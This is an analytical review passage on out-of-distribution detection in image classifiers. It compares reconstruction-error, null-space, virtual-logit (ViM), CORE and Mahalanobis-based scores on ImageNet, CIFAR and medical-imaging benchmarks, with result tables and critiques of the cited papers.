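Suppose an ID vector lies 20 units from the mean with sin θ = 0.3, and an OOD vector lies 12 units from the mean with sin θ = 0.45. Their reconstruction errors are 6 and 5.4, so the OOD input gets the lower score even though it makes a larger angle with the principal subspace.

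To back up the claim about length, Guan and colleagues estimated the average squared distance from the ID mean, which was 393.22 for ImageNet. They assumed that feature values follow a skewed distribution and chose the skew that gave the lowest estimate for ID data and the highest for OOD data. This correction is unnecessary, since a sample variance is an unbiased estimate whatever the shape of the distribution. It does err on the safe side, because it can only inflate the OOD figures, by up to 45%. The table sets their 2023 estimates beside the 2024 AUROCs of the plain error:

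| OOD data | Average squared distance from the ID mean (upper estimate) | AUROC of the plain error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 388.19 | 87.77 |
| iNaturalist | 370.03 | 52.01 |
| SUN | 335.06 | 44.86 |
| Places | 333.76 | 45.19 |

Reconstruction error detects Textures, whose features are nearly as far from the mean as ImageNet's, but it performs at or below chance on datasets whose features are clearly closer to the mean. This pattern fits the explanation, though it comes from only four datasets, and Textures features may also differ in angle. Guan and colleagues did not explain why OOD features vary less.

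The failure also depends on the network. In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 84.01% for a principal-subspace residual on a ResNet-50, across six OOD datasets that included these four. If the four had averaged 57.46%, the other two would have had to average an impossible 137%, so the two tests must have used different network weights or computed the residual differently. Different weights are the more likely cause, because the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance differs similarly, at 55.47% in Guan and colleagues' 2023 comparison and 86.64% in Chen and colleagues'.

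How to interpret the residual depends on the size of the subspace. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Guan and colleagues kept nine directions, the most that ten class means can span. They kept 49 of a possible 99 on CIFAR-100 and 256 of a possible 999 on ImageNet. In the last two cases, part of the difference between classes lies in the residual, so a low-variance residual can still contain class information.

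### Dividing by the length

Guan and colleagues' remedy was to divide the error by the length of the raw feature vector:

r(z) = e(z) / ‖z‖

With this change ID images had smaller errors than OOD images on average, but by their own account the separation was still weak. They therefore used 1 − r(z) as a factor on other scores. One of these is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which tends to be higher for ID inputs. Another is ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy. These are the 2023 averages on ImageNet with ResNet-50:

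| Score | AUROC alone (%) | AUROC with the factor (%) | FPR95 alone (%) | FPR95 with the factor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 81.99 | 84.60 | 66.95 | 62.71 |
| Energy | 86.17 | 88.81 | 58.41 | 49.50 |
| ReAct | 92.95 | 95.78 | 31.43 | 18.66 |

The factor improved every score, and with ReAct it cut the share of accepted OOD images by about 40%. But much of the gain came from the Textures dataset. With the energy score in 2023, AUROC rose by 6.6 points on Textures and by 1.1 to 1.7 points on the other three datasets.

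The effect was mixed on the smaller datasets. In 2023 results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the factor raised the energy score's AUROC from 93.85% to 94.88% but slightly raised its FPR95, from 24.71% to 25.19%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 79.93% to 79.71%. Guan and colleagues found the combined score fairly insensitive to q, with decent results even when the subspace held only 70% of the variance. This is weak evidence about the error itself, because the combined score depends mostly on the other score.

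### Nonlinear feature maps

Fang and colleagues started from a detector that already did well on the same features. It scores an input by the distance to its nearest neighbours among the training features, and it works much better when every feature vector is first scaled to length one. They borrowed both the distance and the scaling. One of their detectors scales each vector to length one and then applies the usual reconstruction-error method. In kernel methods, this scaling is the feature map of the cosine kernel.

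The other detector adds a second map after the scaling. It is based on the Gaussian kernel

k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. PCA with this kernel normally requires a matrix with one row and one column per training image, which for ImageNet means 1.6 trillion entries. Fang and colleagues avoid the matrix with random Fourier features. Each new feature is cos(ωᵀz + u), with ω drawn from a Gaussian and u from the interval between 0 and 2π, and the inner product of two mapped vectors approximates the kernel. For ResNet-50 they used 4,096 such features and ran PCA on those.

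The scaling removes the length factor that Guan and colleagues identified. The Gaussian kernel addresses a different weakness, which is that a linear subspace extends without limit. An input can therefore lie far beyond all training images, or in a gap between two classes, and still have zero error. After the Gaussian map, such an input resembles no training image, so the principal directions can reconstruct little of it. This also makes the score sensitive to deviations along high-variance directions, which the plain error ignores.

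The 2024 AUROCs (%) on ImageNet with ResNet-50 were:

| Feature map | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain error) | 52.01 | 44.86 | 45.19 | 87.77 | 57.46 |
| Gaussian only | 50.83 | 50.33 | 50.46 | 50.80 | 50.60 |
| Scaling to length one | 83.41 | 79.93 | 73.83 | 98.29 | 83.86 |
| Scaling, then Gaussian | 89.32 | 83.74 | 78.91 | 98.14 | 87.53 |
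| Nearest neighbours, for comparison | 86.47 | 80.72 | 75.76 | 97.07 | 85.01 |

Scaling to length one accounts for 26.4 of the 30.1 points gained. The Gaussian map adds four to six points on plants, animals and scenes and nothing on textures. This fits Chen and colleagues' 2023 result that the class-separating directions of a ResNet-50 were better for detecting plants, animals and scenes, while the remaining directions were better for detecting textures.

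The Gaussian kernel alone was no better than chance in this 2024 test, and Fang and colleagues concluded that the scaling is essential. But in 2020 Ndiour and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel without scaling on smaller networks, tuned its width on held-out OOD images, and got AUROCs above 90% in most cases. The failure on ImageNet may therefore come partly from the width, since a large γ makes the kernel value close to zero for every pair of distinct inputs, which leaves no structure for PCA to find. Fang and colleagues list the need to choose kernels manually and tune them carefully as a limitation of their method.

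These detectors are much faster than nearest-neighbour search and need far less storage. In 2024 the scaled error took 0.035 milliseconds per image and 22 MiB of storage, and the Gaussian version took 0.086 milliseconds and 29 MiB. Nearest-neighbour search took 15.59 milliseconds and about 20 GiB, because it has to keep all 1.28 million training features. The storage comparison with the Mahalanobis distance is less favourable, since an inverse covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes only 16 MiB in single precision.

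Scaling features to length one helps the Mahalanobis distance just as much. On the same ImageNet task, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 58.47% for the Mahalanobis distance and 88.14% for *Mahalanobis++*, which scales the features to length one before fitting the Gaussian. So on this network the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error fail for the same reason, and the length of the vectors matters more than the choice of directions. With features of length one, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC about four points higher than the reconstruction error, which may be due to its weights or to its use of class means.

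*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an extended paper by Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), gives another reason for the scaling. PCA subtracts the ID mean from every input, which leaves OOD features with an offset because they have different lengths and so a different mean. This explanation is less convincing than Guan and colleagues', because an offset from the ID mean should make OOD inputs easier to detect unless it lies inside the principal subspace.

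The extended paper also replaces the random features with similarities to a sample of training images, chosen mainly from near the boundary between classes. Fang and colleagues report that this improves detection and reduces computation.

### NECO and the share of the length inside the subspace

*NECO* (2023) approaches the problem from the opposite side. Its name comes from neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to gather tightly around their class means late in training. If ID features lie almost entirely in the space spanned by those means, then a feature vector with much of its length elsewhere is suspicious. The score is the share of the length that lies inside the principal subspace:

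NECO(z) = ‖Vᵀz‖ / ‖z‖

A high value means that the input looks like ID data. By Pythagoras, the squared length of z is the sum of the squared lengths of its two parts:

‖z‖² = ‖Vᵀz‖² + ‖z − VVᵀz‖²

Dividing by ‖z‖² gives

NECO(z)² = 1 − (‖z − VVᵀz‖ / ‖z‖)²

The fraction in brackets is the residual divided by the length of the feature vector. NECO falls as this fraction rises, so the two scores rank inputs in opposite order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. In the example with sin θ = 0.3 and 0.45, the share inside the subspace is 0.95 for the ID input and 0.89 for the OOD input, so the ID input now correctly scores higher.

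Fang and colleagues' scaled error is the same score, except for its centring and its use of a subspace fitted to scaled features. Guan and colleagues' r(z) is similar, but it subtracts the mean in the numerator and not in the denominator, so the identity holds only approximately.

NECO and the relative residual are the same detector, although besides the total length, NECO uses only the high-variance directions and the relative residual uses only the low-variance ones. The success of either one therefore can't show that the signal lies in the low-variance directions. A partial Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this ambiguity, because its high-variance and low-variance parts have no common denominator and can vary independently.

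### Training the network to separate the errors

The detectors described so far leave the trained network unchanged. Shen and colleagues change the network so that the reconstruction error separates ID from OOD inputs. They use outlier exposure, a family of methods that fine-tune a classifier with outside images as examples of OOD data.

Their method, RecOE, first scales all feature vectors to length one and centres them. It then learns two subspaces of equal size, one for the ID features and one for the features of the outside images. An input's score is its squared reconstruction error in the outlier subspace minus its squared reconstruction error in the ID subspace, so high scores indicate ID inputs.

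Fine-tuning adds three terms to the usual classification loss. The first lowers each input's reconstruction error in its own subspace, the second penalises an error below a set margin in the wrong subspace, and the third discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. The optimiser keeps the directions within each subspace at right angles to each other. Each subspace starts at half its final size and grows in steps.

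On ImageNet the margin is 5, which no input can reach. Each feature vector has length one, so subtracting an average of such vectors leaves a vector of length at most 2, and the squared error is at most 4. The penalty therefore stays active for every input and pushes the error in the wrong subspace upwards. On CIFAR-10 the margin is 0.5, which inputs can reach.

For ImageNet the outside images came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. The averages over the four OOD datasets were:

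| Method (ResNet-50) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error, original network | 57.44 | 84.36 |
| Error after scaling to length one, original network | 83.86 | 58.40 |
| *Mahalanobis++*, original network | 88.14 | 49.54 |
| Standard outlier exposure | 81.58 | 61.94 |
| Learned subspaces, feature layers frozen | 88.18 | 46.78 |
| One learned ID subspace, network fine-tuned | 90.58 | 38.18 |
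| Two learned subspaces, network fine-tuned | 91.06 | 36.32 |

The row with frozen feature layers is the most relevant to the low-variance question because it uses the same features as the rows for the original network. The only change is that the outside images helped to choose the directions, and the AUROC was 4.3 points higher than with the highest-variance directions. This agrees with Gula and Bertoldo's 2023 finding that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its usefulness, although part of the gain may come from comparing two subspaces. Fine-tuning the network added another 2.9 points.

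The second subspace added only about half a point of AUROC on ImageNet. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, removing the penalty for fitting the wrong subspace had the largest effect, raising the FPR95 from 4.36% to 29.19%. Removing the term that keeps the subspaces from overlapping raised it only to 4.77%.

Fine-tuning helped most when OOD inputs resembled the ID data. On near-OOD images the AUROC was 88.51%, seven points above *Mahalanobis++*, but on far-OOD images it was 93.60%, slightly below the 94.78% of *Mahalanobis++*. The AUROC was 98.39% on iNaturalist but only 88.80% on Textures, compared with 98.32% on Textures for the scaled error on the original network. This is probably because ImageNet-21K has many photographs of plants and animals, so training teaches the network to recognise outliers like those in iNaturalist and may weaken features that happened to detect textures.

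Shen and colleagues also tried a harder setting in which both the ID data and the outliers came from ImageNet, with 100 classes as ID and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a lower FPR95 than standard outlier exposure (63.57% versus 69.17%), but its AUROC was also five points lower, at 80.78%.

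## Virtual-logit matching: adding the residual to the logits

Reconstruction error depends on the feature vector but not on how the classifier turns it into class scores. A score based only on the logits misses changes in the feature vector that leave every logit the same. Virtual-logit matching combines reconstruction error and the logits in a single score.

### Feature changes that leave the logits alone

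Write the last layer of a classifier as Wz + b, where the matrix W has one row wₖ for each class. If v is a vector with Wv = 0, then for any number λ

W(z + λv) + b = Wz + b

so z can move any distance along v without changing a single logit. These vectors form the null space of W. With d features and K classes, it has at least d − K dimensions. That is 1,048 for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

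Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, built a detector on this fact. They described it as the opposite of the usual adversarial image, because a huge change to the input can leave the output as it was. Their score, null space analysis, is the share of a vector's length that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W:

NuSA(z) = ‖P z‖ / ‖z‖

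where P projects onto that space. A low value marks an input as OOD. *NECO* has the same form, with the principal subspace in place of the span of the class weights.

Cook and colleagues also added the score to the training loss, but their paper is inconsistent about its direction. Minimising the loss pushes the share down for training inputs, while the test procedure rejects inputs with a low share. In their 2020 experiments, they took features from a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, trained a small network on some of the ten classes, and used the remaining classes as outliers. The extra loss term hardly affected classification accuracy. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways to choose them, their score beat several standard outlier detectors but lost to three others, including nearest neighbours. The experiment was also flawed because the Wide ResNet had already been trained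 on all ten classes, including the "unknown" ones.

The null space has d − rank(W) dimensions, so it usually contains only the zero vector when there are at least as many classes as features, as in a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes. Every direction then affects some logit, so NuSA equals 1 for every input.

One way around this is to keep only the directions to which the logits respond most. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds its subspace from these directions, which it finds with a singular value decomposition of W. It needs no training features, which is useful when the training data are private. Virtual-logit matching instead finds its subspace from the training features.

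### The energy score

The logits enter virtual-logit matching through the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for the largest softmax probability. It is

ln Σₖ exp(lₖ)

where lₖ is the logit of class k. (Strictly, the energy is minus this quantity.) The score is close to the largest logit when one logit dominates.

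The logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. ID inputs tend to have high values of both, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In a 2020 example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a largest softmax probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

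In the 2020 tests on that network, a Wide ResNet, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and the AUROC on Textures fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

Liu and colleagues argued that the energy, unlike the softmax probability, follows the density of the inputs. Classification training does not guarantee this, because adding the same number to all the logits of an input shifts its energy score by that number without changing its class probabilities or the training loss. The energy score also depends only on the logits, so moving a feature vector within the null space does not change it.

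### A virtual class for the residual

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, turns the residual into a logit so that it can be compared with the other logits. The procedure has six steps.

1. Shift the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and write z′ = z − o. The logits are now Wz′, without a bias term. With one feature and one class, for instance, a logit of 2z + 6 gives o = −3 and becomes 2(z + 3).
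2. Compute z′ for a sample of training images, average the products z′z′ᵀ, and take the D eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. They span the principal subspace.
3. For a new input, measure the length r of the part of z′ outside that subspace.
4. Set α to the average largest logit on the training sample divided by the average residual length there. This needs doing only once per network.
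5. Treat l₀ = αr as the logit of an extra, virtual class.
6. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits. The probability of the virtual class is the OOD score.

The first step is exact only if the shift can reproduce all the biases. With 1,000 classes and 768 features it generally can't, and the pseudoinverse gives the closest fit. This has little effect, because the score uses the network's actual logits and needs o only for the residual. The second step differs slightly from ordinary PCA because it measures variation around o instead of the feature mean.

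The score can also be written without the softmax. Let S be the sum of exp(lₖ) over the real classes, so that the score is s = exp(l₀) / (S + exp(l₀)). Then

1/s − 1 = S / exp(l₀)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln(1/s − 1) = αr − ln Σₖ exp(lₖ)

The left side increases with s, so both forms rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. Virtual-logit matching is therefore the scaled residual length minus the energy score.

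Suppose α is 2.5 and there are three classes.

| Logits | Residual length | Virtual logit | Energy score | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 1 | 4 | 10 | 12.00 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 4 | 10 | 7.41 | 2.59 | 0.93 |
| 12, 3, 1 | 6 | 15 | 12.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The first two inputs have the same residual, and the second gets a higher score because its logits are weaker. The third has the same logits as the first, which give a largest softmax probability above 99.9%, but its longer residual raises its score to 0.95. Any score computed from the logits alone would be the same for the first and third inputs.

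The threshold for the ViM score has to come from ID data, because the score isn't the actual probability that an input is OOD. On the training sample, the choice of α makes the virtual logit equal the largest logit on average, and the energy score is never below the largest logit. The difference in the fifth column therefore averages zero or less for training images, so a typical one scores about one half or lower.

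### Results on ImageNet networks

Wang and colleagues tested the score in 2022 with ImageNet as ID data and four OOD datasets. Two of these were Textures and iNaturalist. ImageNet-O contains images selected because a classifier was confident about them, and OpenImage-O contains 17,632 varied photographs that Wang and colleagues had people check one by one. Their two main networks were BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. These are the 2022 AUROCs (%):

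| Network | Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
| BiT | Residual length | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
| BiT | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 |
| BiT | ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 |
| Transformer | Energy | 97.11 | 93.39 | 98.66 | 90.46 | 94.90 |
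| Transformer | Residual length | 92.72 | 92.21 | 98.57 | 88.23 | 92.93 |
| Transformer | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 97.48 | 94.24 | 99.54 | 92.81 | 96.02 |
| Transformer | ViM | 97.61 | 95.34 | 99.41 | 92.55 | 96.23 |

On BiT, virtual-logit matching averaged 90.91% in the 2022 paper, 4.3 points above the best of eight other methods, the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. The residual alone was much better than the energy score on Textures and ImageNet-O, but worse on the other two datasets. Combining them beat both on all four, which is good evidence that the residual and the logits contain different information. On the transformer, the method's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.2 points.

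Wang and colleagues also reported averages for four more networks. RepVGG and ResNet-50d are convolutional, and Swin and DeiT are transformers. The 2022 AUROCs (%) were:

| Network | Energy | Residual length | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVGG | 76.38 | 84.19 | 86.07 | 87.81 |
| ResNet-50d | 71.08 | 87.01 | 88.33 | 89.22 |
| Swin | 87.77 | 92.88 | 92.16 | 94.11 |
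| DeiT | 72.80 | 84.15 | 85.03 | 85.25 |

The residual alone beat the energy score on five of the six networks in 2022. As in the earlier comparisons, the number of directions may explain this, since the residual had about 1,000 dimensions on the largest networks. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses every direction, beat the residual on five of the six networks.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 85.9% for ViM on the same four OOD datasets with a vision transformer of the same design, about ten points lower than in 2022. The energy score's AUROC fell by even more, so the cause is probably a different set of pretrained weights. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that scores based on residuals and reconstruction did best on fine-tuned vision transformers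 but not on convolutional networks.

### The weakness on iNaturalist

On BiT, the residual score had its lowest AUROC, 76.76%, on the plant images of iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues gave two explanations in 2022. One is that residuals on iNaturalist were short, averaging 4.65, compared with 5.04 on OpenImage-O, 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 8.16 on Textures. The residual score's AUROC increases across the four datasets in the same order. The other is that the residual is "class-agnostic". Recognising an unfamiliar species requires comparing it with the most similar ID class, and the length of a residual does not include that comparison.

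The second explanation does not fit the other networks well. In the 2022 results on iNaturalist, the residual alone reached an AUROC of 98.57% on the vision transformer and 98.89% on Swin. It also beat the energy score on RepVGG, ResNet-50d, Swin and DeiT. If fine-grained species were hard for any score without class information, the residual should have done badly on those networks too. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from BiT's features, in which iNaturalist images have short residuals. Adding the energy score raised BiT's AUROC on iNaturalist to 89.30%, which was still only third among the nine methods.

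### The choice of D and α

Wang and colleagues used D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and D = 512 for the others. The number of classes is a natural choice for D, but when the network has fewer features than classes, they suggest setting D to between one third and two thirds of the number of features. Performance changed little over a wide range of D in their 2022 tests on BiT and the vision transformer. They also tried multiplying α by various factors, but leaving it unchanged worked best overall.

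The residual differs from the null space of W, although *NECO* calls it that and Yang and colleagues describe ViM as projecting onto the classifier's null space. On the transformer, with D = 512, the residual has 256 dimensions and the null space of W has none, so movement in the residual also changes the logits. The two terms of the score therefore partly overlap, which may be one reason the residual added less on the transformer than on BiT.

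### ID objects in the OOD datasets

Some of the OOD images contain ID objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets and found objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 20.2% of ImageNet-O, 20.0% of the version of Textures that Wang and colleagues used, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of iNaturalist. A Textures image labelled "striped" may show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class.

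A detector that worked as intended would accept nearly all of the Textures images that show an ID object. Since these make up 20% of the dataset, its FPR95 would be about 19% and its AUROC about 90%, even if it rejected every true outlier. On BiT in 2022, ViM had an FPR95 of 4.69% and an AUROC of 98.92% on Textures, so it must have rejected roughly three quarters or more of the images with an ID object. The score was therefore probably responding to something else about these images, such as close-up views filled by one pattern, and ViM's success on Textures is weaker evidence that it detects unknown objects than the AUROC suggests.

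ViM's speed advantage also depends on how one measures it. In a 2022 test on OpenImage-O, with the features already computed, ViM took 1.49 seconds and the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance took 2,135 seconds. Such a large gap suggests that the Mahalanobis code multiplied by the full inverse covariance matrix once for each of the 1,000 classes. Whitening the features first reduces this to a single multiplication, followed by 1,000 Euclidean distances. In 2026 Yang and colleagues measured about 0.01 milliseconds per image for both methods.

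### CORE and the direction of the residual

CORE (short for confidence and orthogonal residual) splits the feature vector differently. Yang and colleagues take the weight vector w of the predicted class and separate z into a part along w and a part at right angles to it:

z∥ = (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

They describe z⊥ as the part the classifier discards and report that it carries a "class-specific directional signature" on ID data. The signature of a class is the average of z⊥ over its training images, scaled to length one. The membership score of a new input is the cosine between its z⊥ and the signature of its predicted class. They standardise this score and the energy score, each with its own mean and standard deviation on ID data, and add the two.

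The classifier does use z⊥. Take two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an input with features (3, 1). Its logits are 3 and 2.6, so it is assigned to the first class, and z⊥ is (0, 1). Doubling z⊥ changes the features to (3, 2) and the logits to 3 and 3.4, which switches the prediction to the second class. Only z∥ affects the logit of the predicted class, but both parts affect the logits of the other classes. On a ResNet-50, z⊥ lies in a 2,047-dimensional space, and only the null space of W, about 1,048 of those dimensions, has no effect on any logit.

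These are the 2026 AUROCs (%), each averaged over eight OOD datasets:

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Membership | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| Energy and membership (CORE) | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |
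| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |

CORE had the highest average of the 17 methods that Yang and colleagues compared, although another combined score did better on both CIFAR-100 networks. The ImageNet figures are based on only about 13 training images per class, which might put ViM at a disadvantage. But CORE still did better than ViM on all three ImageNet networks when all the training images were used, reaching 87.5%, 85.1% and 91.0% compared with ViM's 83.0%, 78.1% and 90.4%.

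Yang and colleagues credit the gain partly to z∥ and z⊥ being orthogonal, which they argue should make the two scores fail on different inputs. But scores computed from orthogonal vectors can still be statistically dependent, and the energy score also depends on z⊥ through the other logits. The measured correlation between the two scores on ID data, which ranged from 0.06 on Swin to 0.49 on the Wide ResNet, supports combining them better than the geometric argument does.

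### Is the residual class-agnostic?

Wang and colleagues called the residual class-agnostic, and Chen and colleagues separated class-specific information from a class-agnostic residual. The finding that the residual has a class-specific signature seems to contradict both. Part of the disagreement arises because "residual" refers to different parts of the feature vector in different methods. CORE removes a single direction, so its residual still contains nearly all the directions that separate the classes. ViM removes up to 1,000 high-variance directions, which on a network like BiT may include most of the directions that separate the classes.

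The scores also measure different properties. Suppose the typical residual is (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, and the network assigns three inputs to class 1.

| Residual | Length | Cosine with class 1's typical residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1 |

ViM's residual term is the same for the first two inputs, even though the second has the wrong class's residual. The cosine is the same for the first and third inputs, even though the third input's residual is five times as long as usual. A residual can therefore contain class information that is not in its length.

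A short calculation shows where the signature comes from. If ŵ is the class weight vector scaled to length one and μₖ is the class mean, then the average of z⊥ over the class (assuming the network classifies its images correctly) is

μₖ − (ŵᵀμₖ) ŵ

So the signature is the class mean with its component along the class weight removed. Like the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, the membership score measures how well an input matches one class mean, but it uses an angle and does not whiten the features. Since a raw angle depends mostly on features with large values, CORE's results are not evidence that low-variance directions carry the signal. They fit the other explanation better, that detection measures how well an input matches a class.

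It is unclear how specific each signature is to its class. In a network with complete neural collapse, the class weight points along μₖ − μ, the difference between the class mean and the overall mean. Removing that direction from μₖ leaves μ with the same direction removed. The signatures of all classes could then be nearly the same, and the score would mostly measure how closely an input follows the average of all ID features. Real networks do not collapse completely, so their signatures probably differ between classes.

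Yang and colleagues reported that the average cosine was higher on ID inputs than on OOD inputs for all five networks. The gap was about 0.05 on the two CIFAR-100 networks, 0.09 on ResNet-50, 0.27 on the vision transformer and 0.33 on Swin. A single direction shared by all classes could also produce such a gap. Replacing the predicted class's signature with another class's, or with one common signature, would show whether the gap depends on class-specific signatures, but they reported neither test.

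The membership score is least useful when OOD inputs resemble the ID classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC on the ResNet-18 was 79.2% for the energy score alone, 77.4% for CORE and 72.0% for ViM. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to near-OOD images whose z⊥ points in the same direction as that of ID images, and consider it unavoidable for any score based on class membership.

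## Medical images: weighting the residual by its own variance

Reconstruction error and virtual-logit matching measure the residual by its length, which gives every direction inside it the same weight even though those directions can differ greatly in variance. In the earlier example with variances 100, 1 and 0.01, the squared length of the residual outside the first direction was 1.01 for the typical ID input and 1.25 for the input with the unusual deviation along the third. Dividing each squared deviation by the variance along its direction changes these figures to 2 and 26.

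The improvement depends on knowing that the variance is 0.01 rather than 0.1, and finite training sets give the worst estimates of small variances. Medical images are a hard case because the important differences are often subtle and the training sets are often small.

### When low-variance directions should count more

For Gaussian features the best weights have an exact formula. Suppose the directions are independent with mean zero, and that direction i has variance λᵢ for ID inputs and ρᵢλᵢ for OOD inputs, so that ρᵢ is the ratio of OOD to ID energy. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score detects more OOD inputs at a given rate of false alarms than the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. Along direction i, the logarithm of this ratio is

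½ (1 − 1/ρᵢ) yᵢ²/λᵢ − ½ log ρᵢ

The second term is the same for every input, so the best weight on yᵢ² is proportional to (1 − 1/ρᵢ)/λᵢ. If ρᵢ has the same value above one in every direction, this is the Mahalanobis weighting. A direction in which OOD and ID inputs have equal energy should get no weight, however small its variance. Equal weights are best only if 1 − 1/ρᵢ is proportional to the variance λᵢ, so that OOD inputs stand out most in the highest-variance directions of the residual.

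### Whitening the residual of an autoencoder

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig presented the detector *MaRS* (Mahalanobis residual scoring) in June 2026. It needs no class labels and leaves the backbone unchanged.

1. Run the ID training images through the backbone and collect the feature vectors z.
2. Train an autoencoder on these vectors. It compresses each one to 128 numbers and reconstructs it as ẑ.
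3. Take the residual r = z − ẑ.
4. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the residuals of ID data.
5. Score a new input by rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

If a principal subspace replaced the autoencoder, the residual would contain only the directions outside that subspace, with their original variances. The score would then be the partial Mahalanobis distance over those directions, computed with the pseudoinverse because the residual has no variance in the other directions. The autoencoder is nonlinear, so its residual can extend into all 384 dimensions of the feature space.

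The main test uses MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of stained tumour tissue that *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) turned into a detection benchmark. The ID images are small crops from breast tumours scanned on one device, and they show dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, or other tissue. Crops from other scanners form a covariate shift, in which the images look different but the classes stay the same. Near-OOD images come from other types of cancer, some of them in dogs, and far-OOD images show cervical cells and breast cells from needle samples. *OpenMIBOOD* compared 24 detectors on this and two other medical benchmarks and found that rankings from ordinary photographs did not carry over.

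Di Salvo and colleagues added two more tests. One has chest X-rays of adults as ID data and X-rays of children as OOD data. The other has skin lesions, with those that arise from pigment cells as OOD data. These are the AUROCs (%) on features from a small vision transformer:

| Score | MIDOG, other scanners | MIDOG, near-OOD | MIDOG, far-OOD | X-rays | Skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
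| Autoencoder residual, plain length | 86.48 | 77.80 | 99.87 | 92.73 | 50.90 | 81.56 |
| Principal-subspace residual, plain length | 92.09 | 82.92 | 100.00 | 92.90 | 57.25 | 85.03 |
| *Mahalanobis++* | 92.56 | 83.80 | 99.99 | 93.09 | 57.24 | 85.34 |
| MaRS | 93.43 | 83.43 | 99.98 | 94.00 | 59.24 | 86.01 |

Weighting raised the average AUROC of the autoencoder residual by 4.5 points. But the unweighted length of an ordinary principal-subspace residual came within one point of MaRS, so most of the gain only recovered performance lost by using the autoencoder. The cleanest test would be to weight the principal-subspace residual by its variance, but this comparison is missing.

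The advantage over *Mahalanobis++* is also less certain than it looks. Di Salvo and colleagues found it significant at the 5% level, using three runs on each of five dataset splits. *Mahalanobis++* gives the same result on every run, so each of its five results entered the test three times. The same kind of test on the five averages in the table gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.31.

Virtual-logit matching did badly on these images, with an AUROC of 45.84% on the other MIDOG scanners, compared with 92.09% for the plain principal-subspace residual. The method needs logits, which here came from a linear classifier trained on the backbone's features. Using that classifier's largest softmax probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of only 46.71%, so the logits probably added more noise than signal.

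### Where the breast-cell images deviate

To find out why weighting helped, Di Salvo and colleagues computed the principal directions of the residuals of MIDOG training images. Fewer than a third of the directions held over 90% of the variance. They then measured the energy along each direction for MIDOG test images (ID) and for FNAC2019 (OOD), a set of needle samples of breast cells. The ratio of OOD to ID energy was on average 1.64 times larger in the low-variance group. Because the ID energy came from test images, underestimating the small variances on the training set could not have inflated the ratio.

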